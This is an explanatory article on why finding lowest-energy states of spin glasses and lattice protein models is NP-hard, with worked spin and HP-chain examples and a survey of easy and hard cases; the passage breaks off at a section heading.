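# Computational complexity of protein folding, spin glasses and other natural processes

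## Energy minima, NP-hardness and the question they raise

Many physical systems lose energy until they settle. As a hot magnet cools, its atoms line up in some pattern. A protein, which is a chain of amino acids, folds from a loose string into its native state, the compact shape in which it functions in the cell. Since the early 1980s, researchers have used computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, to ask how hard it is to calculate the states in which such systems might settle. They have mostly studied simplified models of proteins and of spin glasses. A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way, others have lower energy when they point opposite ways, and no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. In many of these models, finding the lowest-energy arrangement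 is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

Finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in a very crude model. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved this for the two-dimensional HP model, in which a string of water-avoiding (H) and water-loving (P) beads lies on a flat grid and its energy drops with each contact between H beads. Real proteins are far more complicated, but they fold quickly. Muñoz and Cerminara (2016), in *When fast is better*, review the measurements. Older instruments, limited to about a millisecond, recorded folding times from tens of milliseconds to minutes. Newer methods, such as sudden laser heating, revealed proteins that fold in microseconds. Zou, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Proteome Folding Kinetics Is Limited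 by Protein Halflife*, estimated folding times for whole organisms from the native shapes of their proteins. Their estimates averaged 100 milliseconds for the bacterium *E. coli* and 170 milliseconds for yeast, with about 8 seconds for the slowest yeast proteins.

So either a folding protein does something no known algorithm can do, or it does something other than what the proofs describe. We need some terms from physics and computer science to tell which.

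### Energy, traps and free energy in three spins

A spin is an atomic magnet that points up or down. Put three of them at the corners of a triangle and let every pair favour opposite directions, so that a pair contributes −1 to the energy when its spins differ and +1 when they agree. With s = +1 for up and s = −1 for down, the total energy is

E = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃

and there are 2³ = 8 configurations:

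| Spins 1, 2, 3 | Pair 1–2 | Pair 2–3 | Pair 1–3 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ↑ ↑ ↑ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| ↑ ↑ ↓ | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ↑ ↓ ↑ | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| ↑ ↓ ↓ | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| ↓ ↑ ↑ | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| ↓ ↑ ↓ | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| ↓ ↓ ↑ | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ↓ ↓ ↓ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The ground state is the configuration with the lowest energy, and here six configurations tie for it. The energy would be −3 if all three pairs could differ at once, but two spins that both differ from a third must agree with each other, a conflict physicists call frustration.

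*Realization of programmable Ising models in a trapped-ion quantum simulator* (2023) reports an experiment that built the triangle with three trapped ions as the spins and varied the bonds between them. With one or three opposing bonds, the triangle had six ground states. With two, all three pairs could reach their lowest energy at once, so there was no frustration. A loop is frustrated when its number of opposing bonds is odd. *Quantum simulation with Rydberg ions in a Penning trap* (2026) derives the same pattern for three highly excited ions, where six states share the lowest energy and the two fully aligned states have higher energy.

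A local minimum is a configuration whose energy no single small move, here the flip of one spin, can lower. The frustrated triangle has no local minima apart from its six ground states, and a cold system can move among all of them by flips that don't change the energy. A trap appears if all three bonds favour agreement instead and a weak magnetic field lowers the energy by ½ for each up spin and raises it by ½ for each down spin. All-up is then the ground state, at −4.5. All-down has energy −1.5, and flipping any one of its spins raises the energy to +1.5. All-down is therefore a local minimum, separated from the ground state by an energy barrier of 3 units. Heat can carry a system over a barrier, but the typical wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature, so a cold enough magnet that starts all-down will stay there.

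The ground state of that second triangle is obvious, but the magnet may not reach it. A minimum can be easy to calculate but hard for a system to reach, and the reverse is also possible.

A system at temperature T visits each configuration of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A large group of configurations can therefore be more probable than a smaller group of lower energy. Free energy, F = E − TS, accounts for both energy and group size, where the entropy S is k times the logarithm of the number of configurations in the group. For a protein, the unfolded group is enormous and the folded group is small but low in energy, so the chain folds when it is cool enough and unfolds when heated. *HP-sequence design for lattice proteins* (2012) describes the usual picture, a funnel with the native state at the bottom, whose depth represents the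 energy that folding releases and whose width represents the entropy of the chain. The barriers that slow folding are mostly free-energy barriers, which arise because the chain loses much of its freedom to move before it gains all of its favourable contacts.

### P, NP and the translation of one problem into another

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its number of steps on every input of size n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that an efficient algorithm can check, whether or not anyone knows how to find it.

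The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or b or not-c". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Checking a proposed assignment requires reading each clause only once. Finding one that works can be much harder, because a hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments. Energy problems take the same form when phrased as "is there a configuration with energy at most E?"

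A reduction is a fast translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If 3-SAT reduces to some problem, then a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, is NP-complete. Richard Karp, who recalls the episode in *P Versus NP*, followed in 1972 with a technique that researchers have since used to prove thousands of other problems NP-complete by reduction. After that, proving a problem NP-hard required only a reduction from one problem already known to be NP-complete. Lance Fortnow noted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) that whether P equals NP is still open.

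The frustrated triangle can be used in such a translation. In a variant of 3-SAT that is also NP-complete, each clause must contain at least one true entry and at least one false one. The translation uses one spin per variable, with up meaning true, and a triangle of opposing bonds for each clause. As the table shows, the triangle has energy −1 when its spins are mixed and +3 when all three agree. A "not" in the clause reverses two bonds of the triangle, which keeps the number of opposing bonds odd. Where two triangles share a bond, their strengths add. With m clauses, the total energy is at least −m, and it can reach −m exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. An algorithm that quickly found the ground state of any network of spins would therefore quickly solve this variant, and so every problem in NP. However, the construction lets any spin couple to any other, which the atoms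 in a real magnet cannot do.

### Why no single molecule is NP-hard

These definitions apply to families of instances of growing size. Costa (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, gives the example of chess. The ordinary 8 × 8 game has no complexity class, so theorists must generalise it to N × N boards before they can ask how the required computation grows. A single amino-acid sequence is also a fixed instance. Some program prints its lowest-energy shape and stops, even if nobody knows which program, so it is meaningless to call one molecule NP-hard. The problem that can be NP-hard is taking a sequence of any length and returning its ground state.

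Complexity theory does not apply directly to the proteins found in organisms on Earth, because there are finitely many of them. To apply it, someone has to choose an infinite family that includes them, and that choice affects whether the problem is hard. Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, proved that minimising a typical energy function for chain molecules is NP-hard, but noted that the problem they analysed was more general than necessary. A fast algorithm for proteins could still exist if it exploited some property of proteins that the artificial chains in their proof lack.

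They also warned against inferring hardness from the number of possible shapes, as people often do with Levinthal's observation that a protein has far too many to try one by one. Their counterexample compares two problems on networks of points and lines: finding a route that uses every line once, and finding a circuit that visits every point once. Both have exponentially many candidates, yet a simple method going back to Euler finds the route quickly, while the circuit problem is NP-complete.

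Two further limits follow from the definitions. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if an algorithm solves most instances quickly, or all the instances anybody cares about. The theory also describes how running time grows with input size, which may be a poor guide to the running time at a given size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives the extreme example of an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which would in practice beat a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He adds that the distinction between polynomial and exponential time has nevertheless matched practical experience often enough for theorists to trust it.

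### Four tasks that go by one name

Discussions of "solving protein folding" or "solving a spin glass" tend to slide between four tasks:

1. Finding the ground state: given the couplings or the sequence, return a configuration with the lowest energy.
2. Finding a state nearly as low: return a configuration whose energy comes within a stated margin of the lowest.
3. Predicting the state a physical process reaches: given also the starting state, the temperature and the time allowed, say where the system will be.
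4. Predicting the shape of a natural protein: given a sequence that evolution produced, return its native state.

The hardness proofs mentioned so far apply only to finding the exact ground state. Approximate solutions can be much easier to find. Hart and Istrail's *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* gives a fast algorithm for the HP model that always finds a fold with at least three-eighths of the maximum number of contacts, though that fold may look nothing like the best one.

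Predicting where a process ends up is another separate problem, because the answer depends on the history. The triangle in the magnetic field has "all up" as its ground state, but a cold magnet that starts all-down does not end up in that state.

A natural protein differs from all of these because its shape can be predicted without calculating an energy, by comparing its sequence with those of proteins whose shapes are already known. The native state is also not defined as the ground state. Most biochemists have worked from the "thermodynamic hypothesis", which identifies the native state with the minimum of free energy, but Dill (1993), in *Folding proteins*, pointed to experiments in which the biologically active shape may not be that minimum. Dill and colleagues (2007), in *The protein folding problem*, similarly separated three questions: how the forces between atoms determine the native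 shape, how to predict that shape computationally, and how a chain can fold so fast.

### The two claims

If a physical system reached its ground state in polynomial time for every instance of an NP-hard family, and an ordinary computer could simulate that system with only a polynomial slowdown, the simulation would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. P would then equal NP. Anyone who believes that P and NP differ therefore has to reject at least one of these two assumptions.

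One answer is that matter does not solve hard instances and simply settles in whatever low-energy state it can reach. Aaronson (2005) argues for this in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, discussing spin glasses, proteins and soap films, the last of which he tested himself. He compares them to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could get lower by first rolling up and over the edge but does not. On this view, natural proteins fold reliably because evolution favoured sequences that do not get trapped in poor local minima. Aaronson infers that if engineers built an artificial protein to encode a hard instance of 3-SAT, there would be no particular reason for it to fold as quickly or as reliably as a natural one.

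Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein*, inferred from their NP-hardness proof that natural folding cannot be a search for the global minimum. That follows only if natural proteins are among the hard instances, which a worst-case proof does not show. Denef and Douglas (2006), in *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, report that random amino-acid sequences generally do not fold into a unique state, and say this is what NP-hardness would lead one to expect. The observation is important evidence, but NP-hardness does not predict it, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on random inputs. Deciding whether matter really fails to reach its energy minimum on hard instances requires evidence about random instances and real materials, as well as proofs.

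The other claim is that the hardness limits every predictor, however intelligent. Its best support is what Aaronson's 2011 essay calls the NP Hardness Assumption, which holds that nothing in the physical world can efficiently solve every instance of an NP-complete problem. This is stronger than P ≠ NP because it covers quantum computers and any other device that physics allows, including a superintelligence (a reasoner far more capable than any human). If the assumption holds, no superintelligence can efficiently find the ground state of every instance of an NP-hard family.

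How much that would affect predictions about real molecules depends partly on whether the claim about matter is true. If a molecule never reaches its ground state on the hard instances, predicting its behavior doesn't require finding that state either. It requires working out where the molecule stops, and a proof about minima doesn't establish how hard that is.

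## Proofs about spin glasses: which cases are easy and which are hard

The translation from 3-SAT to triangles of spins let any spin couple to any other, whereas atoms in a solid interact mostly with their neighbours. Whether the ground state stays hard to find on a lattice depends on how the bonds run, which signs they have and whether there is a magnetic field. The general energy function is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ − Σ hᵢsᵢ

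where the first sum runs over all bonds and the second over all spins. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ favours agreement between spins i and j, a negative one favours opposition, and its size is the strength of the bond. The field hᵢ favours up if it is positive and down if it is negative. Physicists call this the Ising model, after Ernst Ising, who studied a one-dimensional version in the 1920s. The frustrated triangle is the case with three couplings of −1 and no field. If every coupling is positive and there is no field, the ground state is trivial on any lattice, because all the spins simply agree.

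### Pairing frustrated squares on a flat lattice

A bond is broken if its two spins are in the higher-energy arrangement for that bond. With no field, the energy is −Σ|J| plus twice the total strength of the broken bonds, so a ground state is a configuration that minimises that total.

On a square grid, a square with an odd number of opposing bonds is frustrated, and every configuration breaks either one or three of its four bonds. In an unfrustrated square, the number of broken bonds is always even. If we draw a short line across each broken bond, joining the squares on either side, the lines link up into paths that start and end at frustrated squares or run off the edge of the lattice. Conversely, any set of lines with the right parity at every square comes from a spin configuration, which we can recover by fixing one spin and working outwards bond by bond. Finding the ground state therefore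 means pairing up the frustrated squares so that the paths between them cross bonds with the least total strength.

Here is a grid of 16 spins (o) and 24 bonds of strength 1. The four double lines are opposing bonds, and the other 20 bonds favour agreement.

```
o---o---o---o
| A | B |   |
o===o===o---o
|   |   |   |
o===o===o---o
| C | D |   |
o---o---o---o
```

Squares A, B, C and D have one opposing bond each, so they are frustrated. The two squares between them have two each, so they are not. A path can go through the grid or leave it and come back, crossing one bond at the edge each way. There are three ways to pair the squares:

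| Pairing | Fewest bonds crossed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1 + 1 | −24 + 4 = −20 |
| A with C, B with D | 2 + 2 | −24 + 8 = −16 |
| A with D, B with C | 2 + 2, around the outside | −24 + 8 = −16 |

The all-up configuration breaks the four opposing bonds, which corresponds to the second pairing. In the best pairing, the line from A to B crosses the bond between the second spins of the top two rows, and the line from C to D crosses the bond between the second spins of the bottom two rows. Those two bonds are broken and the other 22 are satisfied. If the top left spin is up, the two inner spins of the second column point down and all the others point up.

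With thousands of frustrated squares there are too many pairings to list, and repeatedly joining the closest two doesn't always give the shortest total length. Suppose four frustrated squares lie in a row deep inside a large grid, with gaps of 2, 1 and 2 steps. Joining the middle two leaves the outer two 5 steps apart, for a total of 6, while joining each outer square to its neighbour gives a total of only 4. Computer scientists call the general task minimum-weight perfect matching, and Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in the 1960s.

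*Exact Ground States of Large Two-Dimensional Planar Ising Spin Glasses* (Pardella and Liers, 2008) credits Bieche and colleagues with translating the spin problem into matching. The original version needs the distance between every two frustrated squares, which takes nearly 4 gigabytes of memory for a 300 × 300 grid. Pardella and Liers instead replaced each square with a cluster of four linked nodes, an idea from Kasteleyn in the 1960s, and found exact ground states for grids of 3000 × 3000 spins. *Ground-state properties of the two-dimensional SWAP spin-glass ensemble* (2026) still relies on the four-node version.

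The argument fails in three dimensions. Inside a cubic lattice, each bond borders four squares instead of two, so a broken bond no longer links just two squares. The argument also fails when there is a field, even on a flat lattice. The field acts like one extra spin bonded to every other spin, and those extra bonds generally can't be drawn on a plane without crossings.

### Barahona's proof for a flat network in a field

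The failure of one method doesn't rule out others. Francisco Barahona proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Ising Spin Glass Models* (1982) that the problem is NP-hard both in two dimensions with a magnetic field and in three dimensions.

The proof for the flat case starts from a problem about networks of points and lines. An independent set is a selection of points no two of which share a line. Finding the largest one is NP-hard, even for planar networks (those that can lie flat with no lines crossing) in which every point has exactly three lines. Emmerich (2026), in *Riesz Energy Subset Selection in the Euclidean Plane Is NP-Hard*, writes out the translation in full. Put a spin at each point and an opposing bond of strength 1 on each line, and apply a field of strength 1 that favours down everywhere. All the J's and h's are then −1, and

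E = Σ sᵢsⱼ + Σ sᵢ

Read "up" as "selected". Suppose that t of the n spins are up and that q bonds have both ends up. To express the energy in terms of t and q, write each spin as s = 2x − 1, where x is 1 for a selected point and 0 for the others. A bond then contributes 4xᵢxⱼ − 2xᵢ − 2xⱼ + 1. There are 3n/2 bonds and each selected point belongs to three of them, so together the bonds contribute 4q − 6t + 3n/2. The field contributes 2t − n. Adding the two gives

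E = n/2 + 4(q − t)

So each selected point lowers the energy by 4, and each bond between two selected points raises it by 4. If a ground state contains such a bond, turning down one of its ends reduces t by one and q by at least one, so the energy does not rise. Repeating this until no such bond remains leaves an independent set, which must be a largest one because a larger one would have lower energy. The minimum energy is therefore n/2 − 4α, where α is the size of the largest independent set.

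The smallest case has four spins, each bonded to the other three. An independent set can contain only one point, so α = 1 and the minimum energy is 2 − 4 = −2. Configurations with one or two spins up have this energy. If two are up, turning either one down gives an independent set.

A fast method for finding ground states would thus find largest independent sets quickly, and P would equal NP. The networks in this proof are flat but irregular, and one might hope that an ordinary square grid is easier. Gu and Perales (2012), in *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices*, ruled that out by building logic circuits from spins on the square grid, with couplings and fields that vary from place to place. With spins written as 0 or 1, the energy a + b − 2ab is lowest when a and b agree, so a chain of such bonds carries a signal like a wire. Three spins can also form a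 NAND gate, whose output c is 0 only when both inputs are 1. One energy function that does this is

3 + ab − 2a − 2b − 3c + 2ac + 2bc

which is 0 whenever c is the correct output and at least 1 otherwise. NAND gates and wires are enough to build any logic circuit, and Gu and Perales found a way to pass wires across each other on the flat grid using further gates. They then added a term that costs one unit of energy if the circuit's final output is 0. The lowest energy is 0 exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete.

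### Barahona's proof for three dimensions

The three-dimensional proof needs no magnetic field. It starts from maximum cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. If every line is an opposing bond of equal strength, a ground state is such a division, with up spins in one group and down spins in the other. Maximum cut is NP-complete even when every point has only three lines, so the remaining step is to fit any such network into a regular lattice.

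The problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them can be encoded in a spin glass by assigning each point to a lattice site and each line to a path of lattice bonds between the sites of its two endpoints. One bond on each path has coupling −1, the others on the path have +1, and all unused bonds in the lattice have 0. If the spins at the two ends of a path differ, the spins along it can satisfy every bond. If they agree, at least one bond must be unsatisfied, and the spins along the path can be chosen so that only one is. If the network has m lines, c of which run between the two groups, and the paths use L bonds in total, the lowest energy for that division is −L + 2(m − c). A ground state therefore makes c as large as possible, and the spins at the assigned sites show which point belongs to which group.

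The paths must not touch each other, which is generally impossible on one flat layer. A second layer lets them pass underneath each other, as wires do on a two-sided circuit board. The problem is already NP-hard for two stacked grids with couplings of −1, 0 and 1, according to the list of known cases in *Verification of Quantum Optimizers* (Baccari, Gogolin and colleagues, 2018). The same list shows that the problem can still be easy on a grid that isn't flat, such as one whose opposite edges join to form a torus, with the same three couplings and no field.

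Costas Bachas published another hardness proof for spin glasses in 1984. *More about NP-completeness in the frustration model of spin-glasses* (1987) pointed out that the proof lacked an important step, supplied it, and proved a stronger theorem.

### What Istrail proved about non-planar lattices

In 2000 Sorin Istrail, then at Sandia National Laboratories, extended the hardness result from the cubic grid to every non-planar lattice in two or three dimensions. These include single layers in which atoms also interact with their diagonal neighbours, so that bonds cross. Cipra (2000) explains in *The Ising Model Is NP-Complete* that Istrail showed each of these lattices contains a stretched version of one particular infinite network, in which chains of bonds can replace single bonds. Finding the ground state on that network is NP-complete when the couplings can be −1, 0 or 1. The proof relies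 on the zeros to eliminate interactions in the rest of the lattice. Related arguments cover various cases in which the couplings take only two values.

Istrail's results also concern the partition function, the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all configurations, from which physicists calculate a magnet's properties at any temperature. Lars Onsager found an exact formula for the two-dimensional ferromagnet without a magnetic field in 1944, and later researchers extended the solution to every planar network. Decades of attempts to do the same in three dimensions had failed before Istrail's work. According to the summary of that work on Brown University's *3D Ising Model* page, partition functions cannot be effectively computed for any three-dimensional lattice. Sandia's press release, *Why, in Superbowl of statistical mechanics, famous players could never cross goal line*, was subtitled "Three-dimensional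 proof for Ising Model impossible".

Istrail showed that no fast algorithm handles every assignment of the allowed couplings unless P = NP. This doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for Onsager's problem, which has the same positive coupling on every bond, and Cipra notes that this special case might still be solvable in polynomial time. Zhang (2019), in *Classification on the Computational Complexity of Spin Models*, explains why NP-completeness doesn't apply to it. On a fixed lattice with uniform couplings, an instance consists of three numbers (the size, the coupling and the field), which can't encode an arbitrary 3-SAT formula. Physicists are also mostly interested in the limit of infinitely large systems, and *Computational Complexity for Physicists* says it is unclear how much of the hardness remains in that limit.

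### A disordered magnet that is easy in every dimension

Disorder alone does not make these problems hard, although all the hard cases so far have irregular wiring or couplings. The random-field Ising model is disordered but easy. Every bond favours agreement, but each spin has its own field, which may point up or down. The ground state is not obvious, because aligning a large group of spins with its neighbours can mean opposing the fields on those spins.

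Angles d'Auriac, Preissmann and Rammal (1985), in *The random field Ising model*, showed how to find it in polynomial time on any lattice. Add two extra points to the network, one for "up" and one for "down". Link each spin to the point its field favours, with a capacity equal to the strength of the field, and give each bond a capacity equal to its coupling. Every configuration then divides the network into an up side and a down side. The links between the two sides are exactly the broken bonds and the links of spins that point against their fields. If C is their total capacity, then

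E = −(Σ J + Σ |h|) + 2C

The ground state is the division with the smallest capacity C. This capacity equals the largest flow that could pass from one extra point to the other if the links were pipes, by a classic theorem. Fast algorithms for maximum flow have existed for decades.

Suppose a bond of strength 1 joins two spins, with a field of 2 favouring up on the first and a field of ½ favouring down on the second. If both spins follow their fields, the cut crosses the bond, so C = 1. If both point up, it crosses only the second spin's link, so C = ½. The ground state has both spins up, with energy −3.5 + 1 = −2.5.

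This argument works for a lattice of any shape. *The three-dimensional random field Ising magnet* reports exact ground states for cubes of 256³ spins, more than 16 million. But the argument requires bonds that favour agreement, because an opposing bond would need a negative capacity, which would turn the task into a form of maximum cut. Angles d'Auriac and colleagues proved that the random-field problem with opposing bonds is NP-complete in general. It is easy on a square grid, because we can colour the sites like a chessboard and swap the meanings of up and down on the black ones, which turns every opposing bond into an agreeing one. *Approximate ground states of the random-field Potts model from graph cuts* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports that finding the ground state in a random field is NP-hard when each spin has three or more states instead of two, even if all the bonds favour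 agreement.

Whether a material has a phase transition, an abrupt change in its collective behaviour at some temperature, doesn't show whether its ground state is hard to compute. Angles d'Auriac and colleagues tested for a link between the two. Physicists believed that spin glasses have a transition above absolute zero in three dimensions, where the ground state is hard to compute, but not in two, where it is easy. The random-field magnet also has such a transition in three dimensions, yet its ground state is easy to compute. Finding the ground state of a spin glass on two coupled planes is NP-complete, but Angles d'Auriac and colleagues list this model among those with no transition above absolute zero.

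A physical system can also get stuck on problems that are computationally easy. Baccari and colleagues programmed a D-Wave 2000Q with instances that combine agreeing bonds and random fields, which maximum flow solves in polynomial time. The D-Wave 2000Q is a quantum annealer, a device in which a network of physical spins settles towards low energy. Checked against an exact method, the annealer found the lowest energy in most cases. In some, however, it failed in all 1,000 attempts, and its best configuration looked very different from the true ground state.

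### Later classifications

Zhang sorted Ising models into 16 types, according to whether the network is planar, whether opposing bonds are allowed, whether there is a field and whether the values vary from place to place. Ten types are easy and six are NP-complete:

| Bonds and field | Planar network | Non-planar network |
|---|---|---|
| All bonds favour agreement, any field | Easy | Easy |
| Opposing bonds, no field | Easy | NP-complete |
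| Opposing bonds with a field | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Zhang concludes that randomness adds no hardness, because the problem is equally hard whether or not the bond values vary. This is true in this scheme because the network is part of the input, so an irregular network can encode a hard problem even when all its bonds are equal. It is not true on a fixed lattice. A cubic grid whose bonds are all opposing and equal in strength has an obvious ground state, the three-dimensional chessboard pattern, whereas finding the ground state of the same grid with couplings of −1, 0 and 1 is NP-hard.

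More recently, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination three heals, coordination four is hard*, studied networks of opposing bonds in which a spin can enter a third state that adds a fixed amount of energy. In a planar network where each spin has at most three neighbours, the minimum energy is easy to compute whatever that amount is. With up to four neighbours, the problem is NP-complete if the third state adds less energy than two broken bonds, and easy otherwise. This is because moving a spin with four neighbours into the third state repairs at most two broken bonds, so it never helps if it adds at least that much energy, and matching solves the two-state problem that remains.

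*A Dichotomy for Planar Graph Homomorphisms with Nonnegative Weights* (2026) classifies the partition functions of a wide range of models on planar networks as easy or hard to compute. Some cases are easy only because the network is planar, and these all come from independent Ising spins with no field. For example, if each spin is an arrow with q evenly spaced directions, the problem is easy only for q = 2 and q = 4, and a four-direction arrow is equivalent to two independent Ising spins.

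### Chosen couplings, zero temperature and exact answers

The hardness proofs use specially constructed instances. Barahona's three-dimensional lattices, for example, contain carefully routed paths, with the couplings around them set to zero. In a real spin glass, the couplings depend on where the atoms settled, and whether such samples are usually hard is a question for the theory of random instances.

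The proofs also concern the ground state, the state a magnet would occupy in equilibrium at absolute zero. At any fixed higher temperature, heat keeps some spins flipped throughout the material, so a large magnet's energy exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows with its size. A warm magnet would therefore not be in its ground state even in perfect equilibrium, so observing it in another state is not evidence about how hard the ground state is to find.

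Finally, the hardness depends on requiring an exact answer. In Barahona's construction with a field, a network whose largest independent set has K points differs in minimum energy from one whose largest has K − 1 points by just 4 units, however many spins there are. In a large magnet, the energy from heat would swamp that difference, so finding the answer by cooling would require lower temperatures for larger networks. The same planar problem becomes tractable if a small percentage error is acceptable. *Classical approximation schemes for the ground-state energy* (Bansal, Bravyi and Terhal, 2007) gives an algorithm whose running time, for any fixed percentage, grows only in proportion to the number of spins.

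## Proofs that models of protein folding are NP-hard

The spins in Barahona's proofs stay in place and only change direction, whereas a protein's amino acids move. The chain keeps each amino acid beside its neighbours in the sequence, and no two can occupy the same place. To prove that folding is hard, one has to encode a hard problem in such a chain. The first proofs, in the early 1990s, used forces or shapes that no protein has. Later proofs needed fewer unrealistic assumptions, and in 1998 two groups proved that folding is NP-hard in the HP model, which biophysicists were already using to study it.

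### Chains at full stretch

Ngo and Marks started from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. They turned each list into an idealised carbon chain. Each carbon atom has bonds in four evenly spaced directions, and the chain can twist about a bond into three preferred positions. Ngo and Marks fixed some bonds in the straight zigzag position and let the others take any of the three. Each number became a rigid zigzag rod with length proportional to the number, and free joints connected consecutive rods.

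The two ends of the chain must sit at fixed points that the chain can span only when fully stretched. Every second bond must then point straight ahead, and each bond in between leans left or right. The positions of the end points also require equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning bonds. All the leaning bonds in a number's rod lean the same way, so the chain can span the two points only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 3, 2, the rods for 1 and 2 lean one way and the rod for 3 leans the other.

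The energy function adds a penalty for every bond length, angle and twist that departs from its preferred value, so the minimum is zero exactly when the chain can reach between the fixed points without any such departure. Biochemists face a similar task when they model a protein on a related protein of known shape and have to fill in a loop whose ends are already in place. A second version of the proof replaces the fixed points with attractions between chosen pairs of atoms, which position the ends.

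Both versions leave out most of the forces between atoms far apart along the chain. In a real protein, those forces help pack the chain into a ball, whereas the best shape here is fully extended. Ngo and Marks also measured the size of an instance by its free joints instead of its atoms. A list of fifty 15-digit numbers needs about fifty joints but at least 10¹⁶ bonds. These chains are easy to fold relative to their length, because the partition problem can be solved by tabulating all the sums that can be made from the first number, the first two numbers and so on. This takes time proportional to the count of numbers times their total. Ngo and Marks accepted that chain length might be a better measure for later work.

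### Forces and frames made to order

*Finding the Lowest Free Energy Conformation of a Protein* (Unger and Moult, 1993) uses a model that looks more like a protein. Each amino acid fills one cell of a cubic grid, and consecutive amino acids must be in cells that share at least a corner, so each cell has 26 neighbours. The energy is a sum over all pairs of amino acids. Each pair's term is a coefficient that depends on their types, multiplied by a function of the distance between them.

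Unger and Moult reduced from the optimal linear arrangement problem, which is to order n items in a row so that the weighted sum of the distances between pairs is as small as possible. Their chain contains the n items, with 3n + 2 inert beads between each item and the next. This padding is long enough to loop out of the row and back, so the items can stand in the row in any order, whatever their order along the chain. The energy of a fold is the same weighted sum, measured along the row, plus a prohibitive penalty if any item leaves the row. The lowest-energy fold therefore gives the optimal order.

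Ten items need only about 300 beads, a realistic length for a protein, but the energy function is very artificial. The energy penalty for separating two items grows with distance, whereas real forces between atoms weaken with distance. The energy also depends on the molecule's orientation in space, so turning the molecule on its side would change it. Unger and Moult suspected that folding on a flat grid with a single kind of contact would be just as hard, but they could not prove it with their method, which needed the extra dimensions to keep the loops apart.

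Fraenkel's *Complexity of Protein Folding* (1993) reduces three-dimensional matching to a folding model in which electric charges attract or repel each other only within one grid step. Three-dimensional matching is the problem of deciding, given three sets of q elements each and a list of k permitted triples, whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a rigid rod with three charged blocks, and each element becomes a pocket in a frame. A rod's handle can always be placed where it lowers the energy by 16, and each filled pocket lowers it by 8. The energy can therefore reach −8(2k + 3q) only if q rods fill all 3q pockets, in which case their triples form a matching. With two elements in each set and four triples, this energy is −112. The obvious objection is that a rigid frame with a set of rods is not a chain, as a protein is.

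Several later proofs used real chains with simple contacts but needed too many kinds of amino acid. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Protein Folding in Lattice Models* (Istrail and Lam, 2009) traces how the number fell. In a 1996 proof by Paterson and Przytycka, it grew with the length of the chain. Nayak, Sinclair and Zwick fixed it at about 10³⁰⁰. Atkins and Hart reduced it to 12, which is fewer than the 20 that proteins contain but more than the two in the HP model.

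### Folding a chain of twelve beads

Ken Dill proposed the HP model in 1985 to capture what many biochemists regard as the main force in folding, the tendency of water-avoiding amino acids to gather in a core. The model represents a protein as a chain of H (water-avoiding) and P (water-loving) beads. A fold places the beads on the points of a square or cubic grid, with consecutive beads on neighbouring points and no two beads on the same point. A contact is a pair of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not consecutive in the chain. Each contact lowers the energy by 1, and nothing else affects the energy.

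Take the chain PHPPHPPHPPHP, which has H beads at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11. Laid out straight, it has no contacts. Bending it around beads 3 and 4 brings beads 2 and 5 together, for an energy of −1. Two more bends of the same kind give this fold, where dots mark the contacts:

```
    P---P
    |   |
P---H...H---P
    :   :   |
P---H...H---P
    |   |
    P---P
```

The chain starts at the P on the lower left, runs anticlockwise and ends at the P just above its start. It has four contacts, so its energy is −4, the lowest any fold of this chain can reach. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, each step along the chain changes the colour, so an odd-numbered bead can only touch an even-numbered one. That rules out contacts between beads 2 and 8 and between beads 5 and 11. Four possible contacts remain, and this fold has all of them.

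Gupta, Maňuch and Stacho (2005), in *Structure-Approximating Inverse Protein Folding Problem in the 2D HP Model*, proved that this is the chain's only best fold, apart from rotations and reflections. The four H beads must form a square, which leaves only one way to fit the P beads around it.

Counting losses gives another way to score a fold. A loss is a side of an H bead that faces a P bead or an empty point, not counting the bead's own neighbours in the chain. An H bead inside the chain has two sides free for contacts, and each contact uses one side of two beads, so

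contacts = (2 × number of H beads − losses) / 2

The fold above has four H beads and no losses, which gives (8 − 0)/2 = 4. There are no losses because the H beads' neighbours in the chain are P beads, which cover their outer sides. The hardness proof uses the same technique on a much larger scale.

### Turning a network into a sequence

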